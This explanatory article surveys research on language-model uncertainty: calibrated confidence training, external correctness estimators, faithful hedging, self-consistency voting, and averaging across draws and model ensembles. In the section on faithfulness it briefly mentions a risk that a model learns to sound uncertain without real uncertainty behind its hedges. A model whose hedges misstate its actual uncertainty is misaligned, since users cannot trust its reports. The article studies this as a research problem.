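A reward based on whether an answer is right gives the model coarse feedback. In "KVOS-TV, 60%", the answer KVOS-TV is either right or wrong, so the model has to learn the 60% from many similar questions. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated draws to give each training question a more precise target.

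They draw several answers at temperature 1, represent each as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and compute an entropy that is high when the answers differ in meaning. Entropy isn't a probability, so they fit an S-shaped curve that converts it into a chance of error, using held-out questions with known answers. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to predict this figure from the question and one answer:

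reward = 1 − max(0.05, |stated uncertainty − target|)

Any report within five percentage points of the target receives the full 0.95. The training changes only a small set of added weights, which the developer can switch on after the model has answered, so its answers stay the same. When used, the model writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and states a number, without generating more answers.

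Training with the entropy targets reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's calibration error on trivia-style questions from 42 points to 7, while training with the Brier penalty alone on the same fixed answers reduced it to 16. The difference was larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that neither version had trained on. The error there was 3 points with the entropy targets and 33 with the Brier penalty, which was no better than the untrained model's.

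This result is promising but narrow, because it comes from one model and one unfamiliar dataset. On those mathematics problems, both versions gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 67% of the time. The entropy targets therefore improved the overall level of confidence but not the ability to spot mistakes. A confidence level learned on trivia might suit one new task but not another.

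The target also depends only on the question. Under this training, a user who gets the answer KVOS-TV and one who gets KOMO-TV would ideally see the same figure, even though KVOS-TV is twice as common. Users can tell from the figure that the answer is uncertain, but not whether the one they got is unusual.

### A separate model that reads the response

All these training methods require access to the model's weights. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) instead train a separate model that takes a question and one response from any other model and estimates the chance that the response is right. The smallest version, with 0.8 billion parameters, performs almost as well as the largest, with eight billion. Each estimate takes a single pass through this small model, which requires far less compute than drawing more answers from a large one.

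Hayes and colleagues trained it on responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to questions from 20 benchmarks on which strong models still make many mistakes. Given a right and a wrong response to a new question, it scored the right one higher 86% of the time. The best alternative that needs only one response combined the model's stated confidence with the response's length, and it scored the right one higher 65% of the time.

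The test may overstate how well the estimator works, for two reasons. The estimator normally also receives the names of the benchmark and the model that answered, and without this information the figure is 81%. Someone asking a chatbot their own question can't supply the benchmark. The data also include refusals and empty responses, which count as wrong and are presumably easy to recognise.

The estimator relies on more than hedge words. Removing them from every response made almost no difference to its performance, and adding them reduced it only slightly. The estimator also uses more than the difficulty of the question, since it still ranked right responses above wrong ones on questions where the models disagreed. The name of the answering model may account for part of that result.

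The ranking figure averaged 81% on 13 models not used in training, but the probabilities transferred badly. Hayes and colleagues report the calibration error for four of these models, where it was between 21 and 30 points. It fell to between 5 and 8 points after they adjusted the scale with 100 labelled answers from each model. A developer who switches to a new model can therefore use the ranking immediately but needs some labelled answers before showing users a percentage.

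Pinocchio also includes a comparison with sampling. When Hayes and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B on their hard benchmarks, methods based on agreement between the answers did little better than chance, and drawing more samples didn't help. The same methods worked on easier short questions. The hard benchmarks may simply have been too difficult for a small model, since agreement was informative in mathematics and science for the stronger reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested. But when a model makes the same errors consistently, an outside reader can notice problems that more samples from the model can't reveal.

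### Matching the draws and matching the truth

These methods have two different targets. Faithful uncertainty matches the response to the model's other draws. *Linguistic calibration* matches the confidence that the words convey to the chance that the answer is right. RLCR and Pinocchio have the same target as linguistic calibration but use numbers instead of words. The table shows how the two targets can diverge.

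| Model | Confidence conveyed | Draws that agree | Answers of this kind that are right | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same wrong answer, flatly | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Always gives the likeliest answer and its true chance | 60% | 100% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Draws from a calibrated distribution and hedges to match | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1 |

The first model is perfectly faithful but almost as badly calibrated as possible. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not correct such cases, because it brings out only uncertainty already present in the draws.

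The second row shows what a model perfectly trained with RLCR would do. It would answer KVOS-TV in every draw and report 60% confidence, because that maximises the reward. Its stated confidence would be exactly right but unfaithful according to the formula. This isn't a fault in RLCR, because once training has concentrated the draws on one answer, their agreement no longer measures how well the model can identify the correct answer.

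The two targets are the same in the third row, where answers with a given probability are right at that rate. A base model that answers factual questions directly may come close to this, at least for its top answers, but post-trained models mostly don't. If a model gives an answer 90% of the time and that answer has a 70% chance of being right, the wording of a response can match only one of these figures. A developer who wants it to match both has to change the answer distribution.

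The conflict arises in practice. Across models and datasets, Liu and colleagues found that faithfulness was mostly weakly linked to how well confidence matched accuracy. When they applied two existing methods designed to improve that match, faithfulness scores fell from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because even the least faithful wording possible would score around 0.25 if all ten confidence bands contained answers, so the lowest scores suggest that some bands were empty. Temperature scaling, a simpler method that adjusts all probabilities with one setting, often left faithfulness unchanged or improved it.

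### The case for aiming at faithfulness

Despite this conflict, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that matching the draws is a more achievable goal than matching the truth. They start from the premise that models are poor at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. In the studies they review, a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one about 70% to 85% of the time.

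Hallucinations are usually defined as false statements, so a model that must avoid them has to withhold answers when it is unsure. Yona and colleagues simulated the effect for a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. If its confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time, cutting the error rate to 5% means withholding 52% of its right answers. If the ranking is correct 85% of the time, the model still has to withhold about 28%. The share withheld becomes negligible only when the ranking is correct around 95% of the time, well above even Pinocchio's 86%.

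They propose to count only *confident* errors as hallucinations. A model could then give an answer that has a 60% share of its answers, as long as it hedges, and the user would still get the 60% of such answers that are right. "I'm confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. They consider this feasible because everything needed to check it is inside the model, whereas introspection can't show whether the model's information about a television station is correct. For AI agents, the same signal could help determine when to search and how far to trust the results.

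The authors answer three objections themselves:

- Work on expressing uncertainty could draw effort away from making models more accurate. They reply that the two are complementary, and that developers already have strong reasons to pursue accuracy.
- Users may prefer decisive answers. They reply that their proposal covers factual claims and not creative work, and that a model can flag one doubtful date without hedging everything around it.
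- Models may contain better signals of truth that researchers haven't yet learned to read. They support the search but doubt that such a signal covers every obscure fact, because methods that work on one set of questions have generalised poorly.

A more serious difficulty is that faithfulness doesn't address errors a model makes consistently. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and concede that only better knowledge can remove them. Users are also least likely to notice these errors, because the model states them without hedging and gives the same answer when asked again. Post-training can make uncertain answers consistent. If it raised a wrong answer's share of the model's sampled answers from 60% to 100%, stating that answer without hedging would become more faithful. Faithfulness is therefore most useful when the sampled answers still reflect what the model can and can't tell.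 Yona and colleagues accordingly list preserving the base model's uncertainty through post-training among the main open problems.

They also warn that a model could learn to sound uncertain without its hedges reflecting real uncertainty, for example by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Eikema and colleagues' results are some evidence against this for their method. Its scores held up on TriviaQA, where the model answers far more questions correctly than on PopQA, so hedging by fixed habit would have lowered its scores there. But the method bases its hedges on answers sampled before the training. If a developer later teaches the model new facts, it may keep hedging on questions that it now answers consistently.

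A model can contain information about the spread of its answers without being able to use it when writing a response. Fine-tuning succeeded on short answers, where the adapter experiment had already suggested that a model can predict its own distribution from the question. The task is harder for a reasoning model, because a faithful hedge would have to reflect the conclusions it would have reached through reasoning it never did.

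## Self-consistency, or asking one model many times

A hedge can warn a user that another draw might give a different answer. Software can go further with *self-consistency*, which draws many responses from one model and keeps the most frequent final answer. This would usually have replaced our user's KOMO-TV with the model's top answer, KVOS-TV.

### How the vote works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for models that write out their reasoning:

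1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it reasons before it answers.
2. Draw many responses at a temperature above 0.
3. Discard the reasoning and keep the most frequent final answer.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" includes a problem that asks how far Henry rode between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. At temperature 0, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled response subtracted both distances from 60 and got the correct answer, 25. Another worked out that the second stop came at mile 45 and also got 25. Self-consistency relies on different lines of correct reasoning reaching the same answer and on mistakes leading to different answers.

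Counting votes estimates each answer's total probability. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes the method as estimating the mode, or most probable answer, of the answer distribution. Sampling at temperature 0 doesn't reliably find that answer, as the earlier example of responses opening with "The" showed.

With 40 draws, PaLM's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems rose from 56.5% at temperature 0 to 74.4%. The gain was much smaller on a set of commonsense questions, from 79.0% to 80.7%.

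With only a few samples, the vote can still pick an answer other than the model's most common one. The table shows how often the vote returns each of the top two answers when the split is 60/30/10 and ties are broken at random among the leading answers.

| Draws | Vote returns the 60% answer | Vote returns the 30% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 75% | 22% |
| 10 | 84% | 15% |
| 40 | 98% | 2% |

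### When voting helps and when it hurts

Voting over 40 draws raises the user's chance of getting the right answer from 60% to 98% if that answer is KVOS-TV, but lowers it from 30% to 2% if it is KOMO-TV. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) points out that the result no longer depends on luck when the number of draws is unlimited. The vote on a given question is then either always right or always wrong, unless there is a tie.

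With enough draws, the right answer will win the vote if it is more common than each wrong answer, even if it doesn't have a majority. Suppose it has a 35% share. If the other 65% is split evenly among 13 wrong answers, each has 5% and the right answer will win. If the 65% all goes to one wrong answer, more draws make that answer more likely to win.

For a fully calibrated model, voting can't lower accuracy across all the questions with the same split, because the sum of the squared shares is never larger than the top share. In the 60/30/10 case, enough votes raise accuracy from the 46% of a single draw to 60%. Voting still lowers accuracy on the 40 questions in 100 where the top answer is wrong, because a single draw is sometimes right on those.

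Voting can lower accuracy on most questions in a test while raising the average. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 responses from two small models to each of 198 GPQA questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

An invented example shows how this can happen. On six of ten questions, the right answer has a 20% share and one wrong answer has 60%. On the other four, the right answer has 55%. One draw is right 34% of the time, and a vote over unlimited draws is right on the last four questions, or 40%. Someone who can't tell the two kinds of question apart should therefore vote on all of them. Bahuguna tried to tell them apart by the agreement among a few draws and by their token entropy, but neither method did noticeably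 better than always voting.

These results come from weak models on four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%, so they give little evidence of how often voting hurts stronger models. But the same mechanism can limit gains elsewhere. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) cites an earlier finding that accuracy doesn't always rise with the number of votes, because more votes raise accuracy on easy questions but lower it on hard ones.

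### Repeated mistakes in reasoning models

Voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another, and reasoning makes them match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered the questions in five mathematics and general-knowledge tests eight times in each mode. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched.

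The smaller model's wrong answers matched each other 51% of the time on the MATH-500 test with reasoning on and 38% with it off. On GPQA the figures were 77% and 65%. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. It was also higher in all nine that Althoubi could repeat using only questions the model often got wrong in both modes, so the increase isn't simply due to reasoning leaving harder questions unsolved.

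Reasoning also left fewer questions on which wrong answers could outvote the right one. Fewer than half the draws were right on an average of 36.9% of questions without reasoning and 13.6% with it. The two effects roughly cancelled, so across eight models on MATH-500, a vote of eight draws removed about a quarter of the errors made by a single draw, with or without reasoning.

When the majority vote is wrong, asking again seldom helps. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition problems to three open reasoning models and took a majority vote of 16 draws. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 draws in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method for choosing among them would have left most of the errors uncorrected.

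Ma and Zhang then collected eight more responses from the same model and replaced the vote's answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. When they required seven to agree, they never replaced an answer. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. When at least six of eight programs had to agree, they corrected about 2.6 answers per 100 cases and made no correct answer wrong. A program can avoid the model's arithmetic errors, but it will still give a wrong answer if the model has misunderstood the problem.

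### Vote share as a confidence estimate

A vote also gives the share of draws that agree with the winning answer, which looks like a probability. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K rose with this share, and suggested using it to estimate a model's uncertainty. The estimate can be wrong because there are too few draws or because the model's answer distribution is misleading.

The error from having too few draws is easy to calculate. If an answer has a probability p and there are n independent draws, its vote share has a standard error of

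√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For an answer with a 70% probability, the standard error of the estimated probability is about 14.5 percentage points with ten draws and 7.2 points with 40. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. Ten identical answers don't prove that a model always gives that answer, since an answer with a 74% probability would appear in all ten draws about one time in 20.

The most common answer's share of the draws is also higher than its true probability on average, because an answer can come first partly by luck. If two answers each have a 50% chance, the leader's share averages 62% in ten draws and 56% in 40.

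More draws reduce these errors, but they can't show whether the model's top answer is true. All the draws come from the same weights, so a misconception in the weights affects them all. If a model gives a false answer 90% of the time, a thousand draws will only give a precise estimate of that rate.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found many confident mistakes of this kind in data from 53 participants in a graduate course, who had drawn 50 responses to each question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's responses agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. When the smaller gpt-4.1-mini was prompted to reason step by step, its majority answer was wrong in 28% of the cases with that level of agreement.

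Some of the agreement came from position effects, such as a tendency to choose a particular letter. Voting can't correct this tendency if the options appear in the same order in every draw. The participants hadn't recorded the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions. The larger model's answers were again more consistent (89% against 82%), but each model's majority answers were right 48% of the time.

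None of the GPT-4.1 models is a reasoning model, but three newer Claude models, including Opus 4.7, were similarly overconfident in an exploratory check. Vote shares can also be too low, as with the base models that became underconfident when they reasoned before answering.

### Semantic entropy

Vote share ignores how the losing votes are divided. *Semantic entropy*, the measure of spread from *Semantic Uncertainty*, takes account of the probability π(k) of every answer:

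entropy = −sum of π(k) × ln π(k) over all answers k

A 60/40 split between two answers has an entropy of 0.67. If 40 different answers share the other 40% equally, the entropy is 2.15, although the top answer still has 60%. The higher entropy reflects more varied answers, but it doesn't always mean that the top answer is less likely to be right. For a fully calibrated model, the chance is 60% in both cases.

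The entropy of the final answers worked well in Althoubi's tests, where answers could be matched exactly instead of grouped by meaning. Across the eight models, it ranked right answers as more certain than wrong ones 83% to 88% of the time on average. The entropy of the tokens within one answer was much less reliable, and on some tests it did worse than chance.

But semantic entropy is zero whenever all the draws agree, even if they are all wrong. Althoubi cites a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues that separated these errors from the rest. When all 15 draws repeated a wrong answer, semantic entropy ranked right answers as more certain than wrong ones only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. For other errors, the figure was 88%.

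### Stopping early

Easy questions don't need 40 draws. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) sets out the stopping rule of an earlier method, Adaptive-Consistency. The rule looks at the vote counts v₁ and v₂ of the two leading answers and treats every possible true split between them as equally likely beforehand. The updated distribution for the leader's share of their combined votes is then

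Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1)

The area under this distribution above one half is the probability that the leader would stay ahead of its rival with unlimited draws. It is 94% after three identical answers, 97% after four, and 89% when the vote is seven to three. With a threshold of 95%, sampling would therefore stop after four identical answers but continue at seven to three.

Komiyama and colleagues use a similar rule that also allows for answers that haven't appeared yet. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, their method used an average of three draws to match the accuracy of a fixed ten, and about ten to match a fixed 100.

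These rules stop when further draws are unlikely to change the winner. They don't estimate whether the winner is right, so four identical wrong answers stop the sampling as quickly as four identical right ones. *CITE* (2026) shows how to certify, with a chosen error rate, that an answer is the model's most frequent one. *BARS* (2026) describes a method that can also return no winner, and states that its guarantees apply to the majority answer, not the correct one.

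### Weighting the votes

A plain vote counts every draw equally, even when there are signs that some draws are better than others. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole response, adjusted for length. With this weighting, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, no better than the plain vote's 74.4%, because the model gave similar probabilities to right and wrong responses.

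Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) got larger gains in *Deep Think with Confidence* by discarding most of the sampled responses. Their method, DeepConf, measures how concentrated the token probabilities are in each response. One version looks only at the last 2,048 tokens, where a long chain of reasoning reaches its conclusion. It keeps the most confident 10% of responses and gives more weight to those with higher confidence. The table shows accuracy on GPQA and on two sets of competition problems, AIME and HMMT.

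| Model and test | One draw | Plain vote, 512 draws | Weighted vote, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 62.8% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The largest gain is 14 points, or about four problems, since HMMT has only 30. In the last row, filtering made the result worse, which Fu and colleagues attribute to overconfidence on problems the model gets wrong. Discarding 90% of the draws leaves only the most confident responses in the vote, and these may share the same mistake.

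DeepConf can also save computing time by stopping some responses early. It completes 16 responses to set a confidence threshold, then stops any later response that falls below it. In its stricter form, it used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 512 responses, and accuracy changed by −0.9 to +7.8 points.

Weighting votes without filtering responses helps much less. Althoubi tried seven kinds of weighted vote on eight models and five tests, with eight draws per question. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting, and weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. These results are compatible with DeepConf's, because Althoubi didn't test filtering and eight draws would leave little to filter. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also found, with 128 draws, that DeepConf's measures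 barely changed the vote unless they were used to remove most of the responses.

One reason for the weak results is that a model can assign as high a probability to a minority answer as to a majority one. When Bahuguna examined Qwen2.5-7B's responses that disagreed with the most common answer, the chosen letter was typically at least 700 million times as likely as the next most likely letter. The reasoning had already settled the answer before the model produced the letter.

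A model that has learned to report its confidence accurately can provide better weights. Damani and colleagues weighted their RLCR model's votes by its stated confidence. This beat plain voting on average across seven datasets, and it also beat choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence.

### Averaging numerical guesses

A vote is a poor way to combine numerical estimates, because it treats guesses of 1,190 and 1,200 pounds as a disagreement. Averaging uses both. Suppose each guess equals the true value plus a *bias* b, which all guesses share, and a random error that averages zero and has variance σ². The mean of n guesses then misses the truth by b + ē, where ē is the mean of the n random errors. Its squared error is

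(b + ē)² = b² + 2bē + ē²

Over many repetitions ē averages zero, so the middle term disappears. Independent errors partly cancel, so ē² averages σ²/n. This leaves

average squared error = b² + σ²/n

More guesses shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. Suppose a model's guesses for the weight of Galton's ox average 1,150 pounds with a standard deviation of 100, and the true weight is 1,198.

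| Guesses averaged | Bias squared | Variance left | Typical error (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,304 | 10,000 | 111 |
| 10 | 2,304 | 1,000 | 57 |
| 100 | 2,304 | 100 | 49 |
| Unlimited | 2,304 | 0 | 48 |

The first ten guesses remove about half of the typical error. After that, almost everything that remains is bias.

### The inner crowd in people

People can average their own guesses too. In their 2008 experiment, Vul and Pashler asked people for percentages, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later asked the same questions again without warning. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, especially when three weeks had passed between them. The second guess would have added nothing if people always reported their single best estimate.

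*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) uses 1.2 million guesses from competitions at Dutch casinos to estimate how much such an *inner crowd* improves accuracy. Visitors guessed how many pearls, diamonds or casino chips were in a large container, for a prize of €100,000, and many entered several times. The researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale because a few guesses were enormous.

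Their model splits the bias in two. Everyone shares a bias μ, and each person also has a personal bias, which varies between people with variance τ². Each guess has random noise with variance σ². The average squared errors are then

- unlimited guesses from one person: μ² + τ²
- one guess each from N people: μ² + (τ² + σ²)/N

An unlimited number of guesses from one person is worth as much as one guess each from N = 1 + σ²/τ² people, where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of personal bias. In the casino data, personal bias varied about twice as much as noise, which gives N = 1.5. Without correcting for players' improvement over time, N was between 1.6 and 2.1, so unlimited guesses from one person were worth at most slightly more than single guesses from two.

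Averaging two guesses from the same player reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% when the guesses were entered at the same time, and by about 30% when they were made more than five weeks apart. With the longer gap, the correlation between the guesses fell from over 0.8 to about 0.5, as it would if people forgot their first guess and thought afresh. But players chose when to guess and could talk to one another, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

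Adding other people's guesses doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. In 2015, the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 86% too high.

### The inner crowd in models

A language model in a fresh conversation has no earlier guess to remember, so waiting between draws brings no such benefit. Its draws still share any bias in the weights and the prompt. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, tested how much averaging helps by drawing 30 estimates per question from ten models. One set of 15 questions asked how many marbles, coins or sweets would fit in containers such as a measuring cup. The table shows the average error as a multiple of the true value, so 1.00 means the estimate was off by as much as the true value.

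| Source of guesses | Median | Most frequent guess | Mean | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.82 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |

The median did best for all ten models. The mean did badly because a single absurd guess can outweigh the other 29, but it hardly moves the median. In the formula, σ² is so large that it is still large after being divided by 30. GPT-4 barely improved on its answer at temperature 0, and the difference is well within the margin of error. One would expect this if most of its error were bias.

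Shared bias was visible when the models predicted Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each US state in 2024. The median again gave the best forecasts, but they still leaned towards the Democrats overall. In a smaller test on the 2025 German election, the median helped less consistently. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the gains may differ in size for current ones, but bias limits the gains for any model.

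### What a right vote says about each draw

When a vote over enough draws is right, the right answer is the model's most likely one, but most draws can still be wrong. Suppose four answers have shares of 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, and the first is right. A vote over tens of thousands of draws would nearly always pick the right answer, but a user who asks once would get a wrong one about three times in four.

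The gap is smaller in practice but still matters to users. In Fu and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b was right on HMMT 92.9% of the time with a plain majority vote and 78.9% of the time with a single response. Someone who reads the first figure as the accuracy of a single response will expect about one error in 14, when the actual rate is about one in five.

The psychologists' doubt about individuals applies differently here, because an accurate crowd can combine pieces of knowledge that no member has in full, whereas if repeated runs of one model reliably vote for the right answer, that is evidence that the model has information favouring it. Each run could have used that information, but the vote doesn't show how often a single run does.

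## Ensembles of different models

Repeated draws from one model can't correct a misconception in its weights, but a different model may not share it. An *ensemble* combines the answers or probabilities of several different models. One model may have information that another lacks, just as one political analyst in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* follows the news in Russia and the other follows the news in the United States. Models with the same information may also make different mistakes, and averaging their answers partly cancels those mistakes.

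### How correlated errors limit an average

Suppose N models each estimate a quantity. Write σ² for the variance of each model's errors, ρ for the correlation between any two models' errors, and b for a bias that all the models share. The average of their estimates then has

average squared error = b² + σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The variance of an average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². The N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² together give the second term. If ρ is zero, this is the formula for independent guesses from the previous section. If ρ is positive, the error can't fall below b² + ρσ², however many models are in the ensemble.

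*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) uses a more general version in which members can differ in bias and accuracy. It finds that negatively correlated judgments are even better than independent ones, because one member's errors then offset another's.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measures the correlations for 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly, so the paper measures errors in powers of ten. On any one question, answers from the same model were independent apart from an error they all shared. That error varied between questions, so across questions two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. For answers from two different models, the correlation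 was 0.591.

The table uses these figures in the formula, assuming the models are equally accurate and share no bias. It shows the typical error of an average as a percentage of the typical error of one answer.

| Correlation between errors | 5 answers | 30 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 45% | 18% | 0% |
| 0.591 (different models) | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| 0.906 (one model) | 96% | 95% | 95% |

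Asking different models is clearly better than drawing repeatedly from one model, but five models provide most of the benefit that any number could. Thirty answers from different models are worth about as much as 1.65 independent answers.

In practice, the models aren't equally accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than for teams of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of its best member. The formula helps explain why. If errors are independent, averaging a good model with a worse one helps as long as the worse model's typical error is less than 73% larger than the good model's. At a correlation of 0.591, the limit falls to 24%.

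All 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below roughly two million and underestimate larger ones. This tendency accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in the error that a model's draws share, and different models' errors remained strongly correlated after correction for it. Some of the remaining correlation may come from training on similar text, and some from questions that would mislead anyone.

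### Shared mistakes

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, a pair gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

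Random picking is a low bar, because a tempting wrong option would attract even models that had nothing in common. Accuracy is another complication, since two good models agree often simply by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure

similarity = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

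Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them by chance, nearly always on the right answer. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28. The full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to the options instead of its single choice.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. If that trend has continued, combining today's best models may help less than combining weaker ones did.

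A vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These figures overstate how alike the models are, because unpredictable events also make errors correlate. For example, two forecasters who correctly give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors.

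Mixed votes work better in mathematics, where wrong answers can vary widely. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) took 12 answers to each problem from Qwen3-235B and chose among them in two ways, by the usual vote and by picking the answer favoured by a panel of four models from different developers, each of which had answered the problem once. On 30 competition problems, the usual vote got 11 right and the panel got 17, the most that any choice among the 12 answers could get right. On the GPQA science questions, the panel led by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The panel may have done better partly because some members are better than Qwen at these problems, but Liu also found that mixed panels had an advantage when their members were equally accurate.

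Liu also calculated how often a whole panel of M models gives the same wrong answer, which no vote can detect:

chance of a unanimous error = chance that all M are wrong × s^M

Here s is the chance that a model picks the most tempting wrong answer when it is wrong. Suppose four models are each wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are all wrong on 0.8% of questions. In Liu's model, a correlation of 0.5 raises this to 12%. With that correlation, they all give the same wrong answer on 1.6% of questions if s is 60%, and on 8% if s is 90%. In Liu's tests, the panel never agreed on a wrong answer to the competition problems, but it did on 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test.

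Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged other models' answers, their errors were about as correlated between providers as within a single provider.

### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them underconfident

Averaging forecasts creates a different problem when the forecasters have separate information. Suppose half of all events of some kind happen, and two forecasters each have their own piece of evidence about each event. Each piece points the right way 80% of the time, independently of the other. Each forecaster says 80% if their evidence points to yes and 20% if it points to no, so both are perfectly calibrated.

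When both forecasters say 80%, the right combined figure is higher. The odds start at 1 to 1. Since 80% is odds of 4 to 1, each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 4, which brings them to 16 to 1, or 94%. Averaging the two forecasts would give 80%.

| Evidence | Share of cases | Average forecast | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pieces point to yes | 34% | 80% | 94% |
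| They conflict | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both pieces point to no | 34% | 20% | 6% |

The average is underconfident because it stays closer to 50% than the evidence justifies. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, as long as more than one forecast has nonzero weight.

A short calculation shows why. Let p and q be the two forecasts, m their average, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a calibrated forecast p, the average of p × y over all cases equals the average of p², and the same holds for q. It follows that

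average of m × (y − m) = ¼ × average of (p − q)²

If m were calibrated, the left side would be zero, but the right side is positive whenever the forecasts sometimes differ. A positive left side means that, on the whole, events happen more often than m when m is high and less often when m is low. In the example, both sides are about 0.029. The theorem applies even though both forecasters sometimes say 80%, because they disagree in the 32% of cases where their evidence conflicts.

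The right side also shows that the underconfidence grows as forecasters disagree more. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a general version of this result.

### When to push the average outwards

Statisticians correct this underconfidence by *extremizing*, which *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) defines as moving an average towards its nearest extreme. In the example, the correction would move 80% to 94% and 20% to 6%. Ranjan and Gneiting propose passing the average through a curve that a forecaster can fit to past cases with known outcomes.

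How far to push the combined forecast depends on how much separate information the forecasters have. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from widely different sources need a large push, while those from close collaborators need little. The base rate also matters. If 80% of such events happen, two forecasts of 80% add no evidence beyond the base rate, so the combined forecast should stay at 80%.

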